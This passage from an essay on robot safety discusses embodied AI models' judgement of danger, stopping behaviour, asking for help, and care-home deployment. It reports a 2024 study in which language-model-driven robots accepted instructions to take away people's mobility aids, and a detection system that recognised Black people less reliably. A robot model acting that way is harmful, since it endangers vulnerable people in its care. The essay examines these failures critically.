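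Neither study compared a model's judgement of danger before and after robot training. The closest evidence is Google DeepMind's (2026) claim that its Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows the company's policies on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, and does significantly better on several tests of physical safety. This suggests that training for robotics needn't make a model less safe. But the gains may have come from training on safety examples, as with the 200 pictures, rather than from anything the model learned about bodies.

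Some failures are hard to blame on ignorance of the physical world. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on tasks for robots in homes and rescue work. Models accepted instructions that included taking away people's mobility aids, although any of them could have explained what a wheelchair is for. The paper also describes an earlier study of a robotics system that identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races. A robot that relies on such a system to detect people nearby will protect some of them less reliably than others.

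### When stopping is the wrong response

Companies emphasize detecting people when they describe their safety measures. Hansen and Xu say that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. This suits a robot moving boxes, but a robot handing the woman her water has to come within reach of her. If it always stopped at that point, she would have to stretch for the glass.

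Stopping can itself do harm. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) considers a robot that is already holding a bottle when it learns that it mustn't put it in the intended place. If the robot abandons the task, it may drop the bottle, so the paper's method guides it to keep holding on. The safe way to stop depends on the state of the world at that moment. Physical practice might teach this well, provided that the training penalises breaking the bottle.

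Sometimes the safest thing for a robot to do is ask. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a further test from Google, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks, among other things, whether a model can tell that a task is impossible and whether it asks a person for help when unsure. Tests like this reward a robot for recognising the limits of its understanding. In the care home, the robot might ask the resident how hot she normally has her bath, then check her answer against a safe maximum.

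### Homes and care homes

Hardly any of this has reached people's homes. According to Rachman and colleagues, most robots in use are still industrial machines that repeat a single task, and there are about 5 million of these. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is about 82,000. But the essay still calls the more versatile robots "glitchy" and sets its care home in 2036. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. That date is best treated as a guess, because he works for a company that develops robots and his estimate has shortened a lot in three years.

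The demonstrations are impressive but limited. Parada describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf, but acknowledges that Google's robots still need to move faster. These are the company's accounts of what its robots can do, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often a robot would fail over a year in someone's home.

Rachman and colleagues show why this matters with a simple calculation. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. If a robot hands the woman ten drinks a day and gets 99% of the handovers right, it will get one wrong every ten days on average. She can tolerate that if the robot puts the glass on the wrong side of her, but not if it spills hot tea in her lap.

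Independent studies of care robots are often less positive than the demonstrations. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes his fieldwork in a Japanese care home that was trying out several robots. One of them, Hug, lifts people so that staff don't have to strain their backs. It lifted well, but the staff were short of time. They stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long, and they wanted that time for the residents. Hug was much simpler than the robots companies are developing now, but a more capable robot could fail for the same reason.
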